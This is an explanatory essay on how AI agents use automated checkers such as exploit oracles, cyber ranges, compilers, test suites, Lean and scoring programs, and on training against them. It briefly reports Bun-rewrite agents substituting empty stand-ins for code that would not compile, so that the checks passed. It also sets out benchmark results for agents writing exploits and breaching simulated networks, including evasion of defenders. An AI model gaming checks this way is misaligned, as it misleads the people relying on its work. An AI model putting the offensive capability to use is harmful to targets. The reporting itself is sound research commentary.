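Writing an exploit meets both conditions. The agent can run the target program on its own computer, where a crash does no harm. Checking is easy because a working exploit lets its user do something the target program normally prevents, and another program can test whether it does.

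Heelan tried this on QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and started from a flaw with no published exploit. They wrote more than 40 distinct exploits across six tasks, which had different goals and different defences switched on. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four.

Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. Most tasks took less than an hour. GPT-5.2 solved the hardest in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, or nearly $150 including the parallel runs. Heelan found that spending more kept producing solutions as the tasks got harder, and the budget ran out before the models reached their limit.

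Heelan cautions that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is at most a tenth as complex. Heelan also notes that the exploits relied on known gaps in the defences, as human-written exploits usually do, and did not defeat any defence in a new and general way. Since both models were among the best of their time, the experiment can't show whether a weaker model would have succeeded with more tokens.

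### Two models on Firefox

Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws the model had found in Firefox, and counted an attempt as a success only if it read and wrote a file on the target system. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. Both were crude and worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's usual defences.

Carlini and colleagues then turned the experiment into a formal benchmark for Mythos Preview. In 250 trials the model wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more.

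Each of the two exploits from Opus 4.6 cost about $2,000. If "several hundred" attempts means 300, it succeeded in about 0.7 percent of them, against 72 percent for Mythos Preview. By the coverage formula, Opus 4.6 would need roughly 190 attempts to match Mythos Preview's chance of success in one attempt, which a determined attacker could afford. This estimate is rough because the earlier runs were less controlled and the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Mythos Preview's successes were also less varied than the total suggests, since nearly all of them relied on the same two flaws.

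Even Mythos Preview can't exploit every vulnerability it finds. It found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not write a working exploit for it.

### How far each model gets

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures where each model gets stuck when exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its normal defences switched on. The models receive the flawed code and the repair, so they don't have to find the flaws themselves. Programs check for 16 achievements, which range from reaching the flawed code and causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Many of the checks use new random values each time, so a memorised or invented answer fails. Each model had 300 turns and could call the grader as often as it liked within them.

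The eight publicly available models routinely reached the flawed code and caused crashes. None of them ran code of its choice in the main version of the test, although GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw with OpenAI's own scaffold. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws without a special scaffold.

A second version of the test added prompts that encouraged models to keep going or warned them that their turns were running out. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 flaws across both versions, and that no other model in the standard scaffold reached it. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley verified the results. With three trials per flaw in each version, every model had 246 trials. A model that succeeded in 1 percent of trials on average would have had about a 92 percent chance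 of at least one success. The other models might still have succeeded a few times if they had been given thousands of trials.

Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 18 to one in fully working exploits, but its average number of achievements was a little over twice as high. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 achievements without the extra prompts, and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30 in OpenAI's scaffold.

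All the models had the same oracle, which was practically free to run and very hard to fool. It could confirm a crash produced by any of them. It was just as cheap to run for the final step, but most of the models never produced anything that passed. The same oracle can therefore make one model dangerous without making another more capable.

On *ExploitGym*, a larger benchmark of 898 known flaws, each model had two hours per flaw, with some defences switched off. To pass, an agent had to break into the target and retrieve a secret string. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview retrieved 226 strings and Opus 4.6 retrieved 36. Checking the string doesn't show which flaw the agent used, so a model judge read the attempts and credited 157 of Mythos Preview's successes and 15 of Opus 4.6's to the intended flaw. The automated string check was still enough for measuring danger, because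 an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

Models differed less when they attacked smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money. The oracle is a simulation that adds up how much the agent steals. With eight tries at each of 12 contracts, Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulated funds, about 75 percent more than the next model. Much of the gap arose because only Mythos Preview succeeded on every contract.

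OpenAI's newer models have since scored highly on the original ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on figures that OpenAI published in September 2026, lists scores of 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then built a version from flaws of the previous three months, and the scores dropped to 39.0 and 11.5 percent. The new flaws may be harder, or the models may have read about the old ones in training. Either way, Astra scored about 3.4 times as high as Sol on the new flaws, which neither model could have memorised, compared with 1.3 times as high on the original benchmark.

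### When one mistake ends the search

An exploit writer can fail a thousand times in private and then use the version that works. Heelan points out that much of a real intrusion doesn't allow this. Getting into a network, moving between its machines, staying there and taking data out all require some searching inside the target itself. If the defenders notice a wrong move, they can throw the agent out, which may end the operation. The agent still has a rough oracle, because a password either opens a machine or doesn't, but it can't reliably reset the target after a failed attempt.

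A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose each attempt inside the network reaches the goal with probability *p*, gets the agent caught with probability *d*, and otherwise lets it try again. Then

chance of succeeding before being caught = *p* / (*p* + *d*)

If *d* is 5 percent, a model that succeeds on 2 percent of its attacks has a 29 percent chance of reaching the goal, however many tokens it can use. A model that succeeds on 40 percent has an 89 percent chance. The weaker model is probably also easier to detect, which would widen the gap. Offline, where *d* is zero, both models eventually reach the goal.

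Heelan considered the QuickJS results weak evidence about such tasks and suggested watching a similar job, site reliability engineering, which keeps companies' live systems running. These engineers can also make mistakes they can't undo, such as deleting a customer database. In January 2026 Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated their work.

An agent can sometimes do part of the search offline. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a security company that worked with OpenAI, describes a task in which the model had to change a text message on a phone without permission. The model tested its method on data it had created, and changed the real message only after the method worked. A reliable exploit also helps, because an attacker may have only one chance to use it. For one ExploitBench flaw, the published exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview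 wrote one that worked almost every time.

Being caught also matters less to an attacker who will accept any victim, since they can try another network. In September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that attacks had not yet risen to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's view that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models", and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Attackers therefore don't need the best model to break into poorly defended networks.

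### Simulated networks without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures intrusion skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The first rows of the table below come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, and the 100-million-token results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

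| Model | Released | Tokens per run | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100 million | 22 |

Opus 4.6 got about six steps further with ten times as many tokens, and Mythos Preview got about six steps further than that on the same budget. Progress rose with the logarithm of the budget and showed no sign of levelling off at 100 million tokens. If that trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens per run to get as far as Mythos Preview. That would cost about $850 at AISI's price of roughly $85 per 100 million tokens.

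But that kind of extrapolation can fail. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as GLM-5.2, though it cost $1.19 per run, so an attacker could buy about 70 runs for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Extra runs help little if they all stop at the same obstacle. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

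Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in The Last Ones in three of ten runs, and no earlier model had completed it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed it in six of ten runs. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs. By July, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were getting nearly to the end.

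None of these runs tested Heelan's worry about detection. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The agents also started with access to the network, so they didn't have to break in. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks.

### A hardened network

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, describes a range that simulates a research company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research section's Windows systems in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's remaining run.

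The newer GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run against 42.6 hours and $429 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The agents received only a goal. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

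Zero Energy had software that automatically protected individual machines, but it had no security team and no person or AI responding to incidents. Nobody would therefore investigate and remove an agent that ran into a defence. A staffed security team might well notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. A fault in the range's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off one standard Windows protection because it worked poorly in the simulation. OpenAI's usual misuse safeguards were also off.

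There is still little evidence about active defenders. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attacking agents succeeded between 0 and 55 percent of the time once the company's automated defender could change the network's rules during the attack, but the company is promoting its own technology. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 percent of long attack scenarios, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks about evasion, the skill closest to Heelan's worry, the two models scored 52 and 51 percent. Models may therefore be improving at attacks much faster than at staying hidden.

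On Zero Energy, all three OpenAI models had the same goal of recovering one administrator credential. A program can check such a credential almost instantly and at almost no cost, whichever model submits it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come close to finishing The Last Ones, never found the right credential.

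## Compilers, test suites, proof checkers and scoring programs

Agents now use automated oracles that programmers and mathematicians had long before agents existed. These oracles differ greatly in what a pass guarantees. Code that compiles follows the rules of its language but may still do the wrong thing. Code that passes its tests gives the right results in the cases those tests cover. A formal proof that passes a proof checker is correct, though the theorem may not be the one its author intended. A scoring program only ranks candidates, so the best one may still be poor.

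### Compilers

How much a compiler checks depends on the language. In C or Zig, code that uses memory after releasing it will usually compile. Rust's compiler rejects most such code without running it, because it tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory. AddressSanitizer, which checks a program as it runs, can find such an error only when an input triggers it.

This difference was the reason for one of the largest programming jobs that agents have done. Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig. Its developers ran AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed the program around the clock, but memory errors kept turning up. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude agents translated the whole program into Rust in 11 days. (Anthropic owns Bun, and the agents ran on an unreleased version of Claude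 Fable 5.)

The agents first translated all 1,448 files without compiling anything. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which a script grouped by file and divided among 64 agents. In each group of four, one agent corrected the errors, two reviewed the corrections for faults, and the fourth applied the reviewers' suggestions. The work could be divided this way because each error message identified a place in the code, which a single "fail" for the whole program would not have done.

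Some agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepts. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem disappeared within hours. The reviewers also caught code that compiled but released memory while another library was still using it. In both cases a model judged something the compiler doesn't check.

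Sumner did not repeat the job with a weaker model. Smaller experiments suggest that compiler messages help only when they concern the mistakes a model makes. They did not help GPT-4 in Han and colleagues' Python tests, probably because its mistakes were logical ones. A translation into a stricter language, by contrast, produces thousands of mistakes that a compiler can detect. The model also has to use the feedback well, and in *CUDABeaver* only four of seven models did better by revising their code than by starting over.

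### Test suites

Once the Rust version compiled, it crashed on startup. The agents then needed an oracle for the program's behavior, and Bun's test suite provided one. The tests are written in TypeScript and run Bun from the outside, so they work equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux the suite makes nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. The new version eventually passed the whole suite on all six platforms, and Sumner confirmed that no tests had been skipped or deleted. Model usage cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

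Users and developers later found 19 faults that the old version did not have. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the agents translated a Zig check into a Rust check that contained a step the program needed. Rust removes such checks from the version it builds for users, so that version lacked the step, although the developers' version worked. Another fault came from a placeholder value an agent had left in place. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that.

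Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines of new code, and the developers have fixed them all. The suite had also missed faults in the old version, since the new one fixes 128 that were in the last Zig release. The developers have since added another oracle by fuzzing every part of Bun that parses a file format. The fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes after 100 billion runs.

### Reference programs

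Someone has to work out the expected result for each test in advance, but a reference program, which already does the job correctly, can supply the expected result for any input. It can also help locate a fault, as an Anthropic experiment in early 2026 showed. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000.

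At first, each agent worked on a different failing test. This stopped working when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, because the kernel is effectively a single test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If not, the script compiled more of the files with GCC to narrow down the fault. When one file out of 1,000 is at fault, halving the number of candidate files with each build finds it in about ten builds. Agents running the same model as before could now work on different bugs in different files, because the oracle gave them much more information.

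Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. The compiler from Opus 4.6 built Linux for three types of processor, as well as several large databases, and passed 99 percent of most test suites. The stronger model evidently mattered, but Carlini kept improving the tests and scaffold during the work. He doesn't report which versions the earlier models used, so they may have had less help.

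The finished compiler also had weaknesses that the tests did not measure. Even with all optimisations on, it produced slower programs than GCC does with them all off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini could not get the model to overcome this problem. Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code for Modular and compared it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might write early in a project.

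MirrorCode, a benchmark by the research organisations Epoch AI and METR, allows a more controlled comparison. Models have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code and reproduce their output exactly, including on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed on the most complex programs. Budget was probably not the main obstacle, since one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI acknowledges that the models had probably been trained on many of the original programs, but they also rebuilt several that they showed no sign of having memorised.

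### Code that passes but isn't good enough to merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of open-source maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change (a pull request, or PR) into a project's official code. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five models. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know which changes came from an AI.

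The maintainers also reviewed changes by human programmers that their projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore treated 68 percent as a perfect score, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' reviews than when based on tests.

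Many of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or did not fix the bug, despite passing the tests. Claude Opus 4 passed many more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes, because most of the additional passing changes were poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

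These models are now more than a year old, and METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on what they could do. A human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer criticises it, but the models had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions would solve many of the quality problems, but those instructions have to come from someone who knows what the maintainers want.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn maintainers' standards into an automated oracle. For its FrontierCode benchmark, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing realistic problems and grading criteria for projects they maintain. The grading combines tests with rubrics and other checks, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. A solution's score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, but the score is zero if the solution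 fails any criterion a maintainer would require before merging it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces the second version, which puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a bug report may mention a fault in one place when similar code nearby has the same fault. A thorough programmer would fix both. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
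|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 10.4 points to 27.8. The stricter criteria may explain much of this, because a model can't use error messages to meet a requirement it hasn't noticed. But the tasks also became larger, and their reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code on average, so the benchmark can't separate the two causes. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 percent for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

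FrontierCode's checks take little effort to run but a great deal to write, and they cover only the tasks they were written for. Even the code that maintainers had merged was an unreliable standard. Cognition's reference solution differs from the merged code in 80 percent of the tasks, because the company's audits often found cases that the original programmers had missed.

### Proof checkers

A test suite can try only some of the possible inputs, but a proof covers all of them. In the proof language Lean, an author states a theorem formally and supplies a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a weak model wrote the proof.

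In August 2026, Claude agents used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof and supplied every detail that human readers can do without. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the work took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean.

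The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If the statement had mistakenly required *n* to be greater than 2 and less than 3, the theorem would have applied to no whole number, and Lean would have accepted a trivial proof. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that the statement the agents proved was the same as the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. Checking that the statement has the intended meaning is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement takes one line and uses only basic arithmetic. It is much harder for a theorem that depends on pages of new definitions, or for a claim that a large program is secure.

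The agents themselves wrote roughly 30,000 intermediate statements. An error in one of these could not make the final theorem false, but it could waste days of work, because a failed proof attempt doesn't show that the statement is false. The agents had to rely on their own judgement to find these errors. They reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes several false ones they caught. On the last day, one false statement got through a review in which an agent had reasoned about a case instead of calculating it. A second agent did the calculation and found a counterexample.

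The agents' work platform, Prove2Me, checked each theorem separately, assuming that any other theorems used in its proof were true. In principle, two theorems could each have relied on the other. After the platform marked the last theorem as proved, Anthropic still had to recompile everything and confirm that the reasoning was not circular. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checking programs accepted it.

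The list of axioms matters because a proof can look valid in Lean when it isn't. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof of a few lines that Lean's editor marked as correct. The security company had found a text operation for which Lean's definition and its compiled code gave different results, and anything can be proved from such a contradiction. The proof used an extra axiom that makes Lean trust its compiler, so the kernel was not at fault. A standard command for listing a proof's axioms revealed the extra one. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

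A change of scaffold made the Fermat project possible. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped coordinating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, which keeps a map of all the statements and how they depend on one another. Lean was the checker throughout, so an almost perfect oracle was not enough for a project of this size.

The proof has the same kind of shortcoming as the code that maintainers rejected, since most of it, according to Anthropic, is not in a form that Mathlib would accept. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. He still considers it an extraordinary achievement in formalisation that others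 can build on.

### Small and large models with the same proof checker

Open models allow a direct comparison on shorter proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) tests two sizes of the same theorem-proving model on miniF2F, a set of problems taken mostly from school mathematics competitions. The figures are percentages of problems for which Lean accepted at least one proof.

| Model | 32 attempts | 8,192 attempts |
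|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 75.6 | 82.0 |
| 671 billion parameters | 82.4 | 88.9 |

The small model needed 8,192 attempts to do about as well as the large one did with 32. The large model uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time, so each of its attempts takes roughly five times as much computation as one by the small model. If their proofs are about equally long, the small model used nearly 50 times as much computation for a similar result. When both models made the same number of attempts, the gap between them hardly changed, from 6.8 points to 6.9.

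*Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a better small model that did close the gap. With 8 billion parameters, it proved 84.6 percent of the miniF2F problems in 32 attempts at each, slightly more than DeepSeek's large model. On harder problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, a 32-billion-parameter version proved 86 with 184 attempts at each, while DeepSeek's large model had proved 47 with 1,024. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do with a proof checker. Much depends on how its developers trained it, which is covered in the next section.

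None of this shows that small models could have managed the Fermat proof, for which Anthropic used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. But projects somewhat below that scale are already affordable. Agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### FunSearch

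For many problems nobody knows the best answer, but a program can easily tell which of two answers is better. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which used a language model with an oracle of this type to make new mathematical discoveries.

One of their problems was to find the largest possible cap set in a grid of points in several dimensions, where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a selection of these points in which no three lie on a line, counting lines that leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, far too many for a computer to try every selection.

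FunSearch doesn't ask the model for a cap set. The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The model's job is to write the function that sets the priorities. The search then works as follows:

1. The system picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt in order of score and asks the model to write the next version.
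3. It runs the new function and counts the points in the resulting cap set. That number is the score.
4. It discards functions that crash or take too long and adds the rest to the database.

The database consists of separate groups that develop independently, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search. Periodically, the system empties the worst half of the groups and restarts each with a good function from one of the remaining groups.

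After about a million samples from the model, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Nobody had to trust the model, because the researchers' own program can only build valid cap sets and the points can be counted exactly. But the score can't show whether a larger cap set exists.

The researchers chose a fast model over a slower, better one. They found that the choice made little difference as long as the model had been trained on enough code.

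### AlphaEvolve and its open versions

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch's successor, uses the loop from the first section, but it can change hundreds of lines of code instead of one short function. The user marks the parts that the system may change, and the model replies with a list of edits to them. Because a full evaluation may take hours, the system can run quick tests on new programs first and save the slower tests for those that do well.

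The original system used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce occasional better ones. Among other results, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve worked better with stronger models. In a test on two problems, its results were worse when only a small model wrote the code. AlphaEvolve also needed thousands of samples where FunSearch had needed millions. The formula (*a* + *c*) / *p* may explain the difference. FunSearch's checks were so fast that a low chance of success per attempt hardly mattered. When a check takes hours, *c* is large, and a stronger model's higher *p* soon makes up for its larger *a*. A small model is also more likely to break something when it edits a long program, as in AlphaEvolve,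 than when it rewrites a function of ten or twenty lines, as in FunSearch.

Small open models have nevertheless matched AlphaEvolve on some of its published problems. On the 26-circle packing problem, Beck and colleagues' models needed about 7,000 candidates to beat AlphaEvolve's score. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), an open system that used several leading commercial models of its time, beat it with about 150. The two systems searched in different ways, so the models may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference in candidates fits the pattern in theorem proving, where a smaller model could reach the same result with many more attempts. Circle packings take very little time to score, so thousands of attempts are practical.

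A hint about the solution can matter as much as the number of attempts. On the problem about sets of integers, Beck and colleagues came within about 1 percent of AlphaEvolve's score only after telling the model what the best known solutions look like. Matching a known record is therefore easier than setting one, because people working on a new problem have no such hint.

The leading models perform similarly when they work with the same scoring programs. In FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, the central piece of code is removed from each of 48 published computer science projects, and agents try to write a replacement that performs better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks, two Gemini 4 models on 26 each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 24 and GPT-6 Astra on 22 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*). With only 48 tasks, chance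 could account for much of that spread. To pass, an agent's code has to beat the researchers' code on the workloads from their paper, but it may do worse on others.

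## Training a model against an oracle

The searches described so far leave the model unchanged. After AlphaEvolve finds a better program, the model starts the next problem no more capable than before. A developer can also use an oracle's verdicts to train the model, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR was the main method behind the "reasoning models" that began with OpenAI's o1.

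### How the training works

A language model first learns by imitation, predicting the next word or word fragment in text that people mostly wrote. As *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* explains, the reinforcement learning that follows works differently, because the model gets a problem to solve instead of a text to continue. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
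2. The oracle scores each attempt. It usually gives 1 if the final answer matches the known answer or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that the successful attempts become more likely and the failed ones less likely.
4. The adjusted model attempts the next problem.

Many algorithms compare each attempt with the average of its group. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below, and these differences determine how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages each attempt. If all eight fail, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. About 15 percent of groups of eight contain at least one success when the model succeeds 2 percent of the time, but fewer than one in a thousand do when it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

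Suppose training against an oracle raises a model's chance of success from 2 to 40 percent. Before training, the model needed about 26 attempts and a reliable oracle to match what it now achieves in one attempt without an oracle. The model has kept part of the benefit of the checking done during training. If someone later removes the oracle to test how much the skill depends on it, performance will hold up and they will attribute the skill entirely to the model, even though the model acquired it from an oracle.

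A developer may train a model against an oracle that no user could have. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from training problems that a developer can check only with privileged information. In competition mathematics, for example, the developer has the answer key. Someone with a new mathematics problem has no key, but can still benefit from a model trained with one.

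### The verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a rule for which tasks this training can conquer. The "verifier's law", which Wei (2025) set out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
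- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them.

Wei argues that a neural network learns most when it can make many small adjustments, each based on a clear signal. Slow checks reduce the number of adjustments, and unreliable checks make the signal less clear. Proposing a new diet takes seconds, but finding out whether it makes people healthier takes years, so a developer could not train a model to propose diets this way.

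Preparing a check in advance can make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good test suite saves people from reading every program. The preparation can be expensive, as it was for Cognition's FrontierCode.

Wei's main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But Wei points out that a benchmark that didn't meet the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly measure progress on verifiable tasks, their benchmarks will show progress on those tasks whether or not the law is true. A proper test would also measure progress on tasks that are hard to verify.

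The five conditions also describe only the task, but training depends on the model too. A perfect oracle is useless for training if the model's attempts all get the same score. Wei's fifth condition helps because a model can learn from a slightly better score long before it solves the task fully. The law is hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and one can always say that an unsolved task wasn't possible.

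### New abilities or fewer attempts?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested many researchers' belief that RLVR teaches models new ways to reason, much as game-playing programs discovered new strategies in Go. They gave trained models and the base models they came from the same problems and counted how many each solved with one attempt and with many.

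The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on mathematics, programming and visual problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved with 256 attempts fell steadily.

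An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 5% | 0% |
| Average success with one attempt | 12.5% | 45% |
| Average coverage with 100 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

The training maximises the average success of single attempts, and that average can rise even when the model loses a rare solution to problem B. Yue and colleagues found this pattern. After training, the model solved more problems on almost every attempt, but there were also more problems it never solved. On AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could.

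A base model might guess the right number if it tries often enough, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on five of six from AIME. The results were similar in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a candidate program has to pass every test.

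The lost coverage matters only to users who have an oracle. If a base model solves a problem once in 128 attempts, the user has to recognise the correct attempt, which on Minerva takes the answer key. Users don't need an oracle to benefit from the trained model's lead with one attempt. RLVR therefore helps most where users can't check answers themselves, while a user with a cheap, reliable oracle may sometimes do better with the base model.

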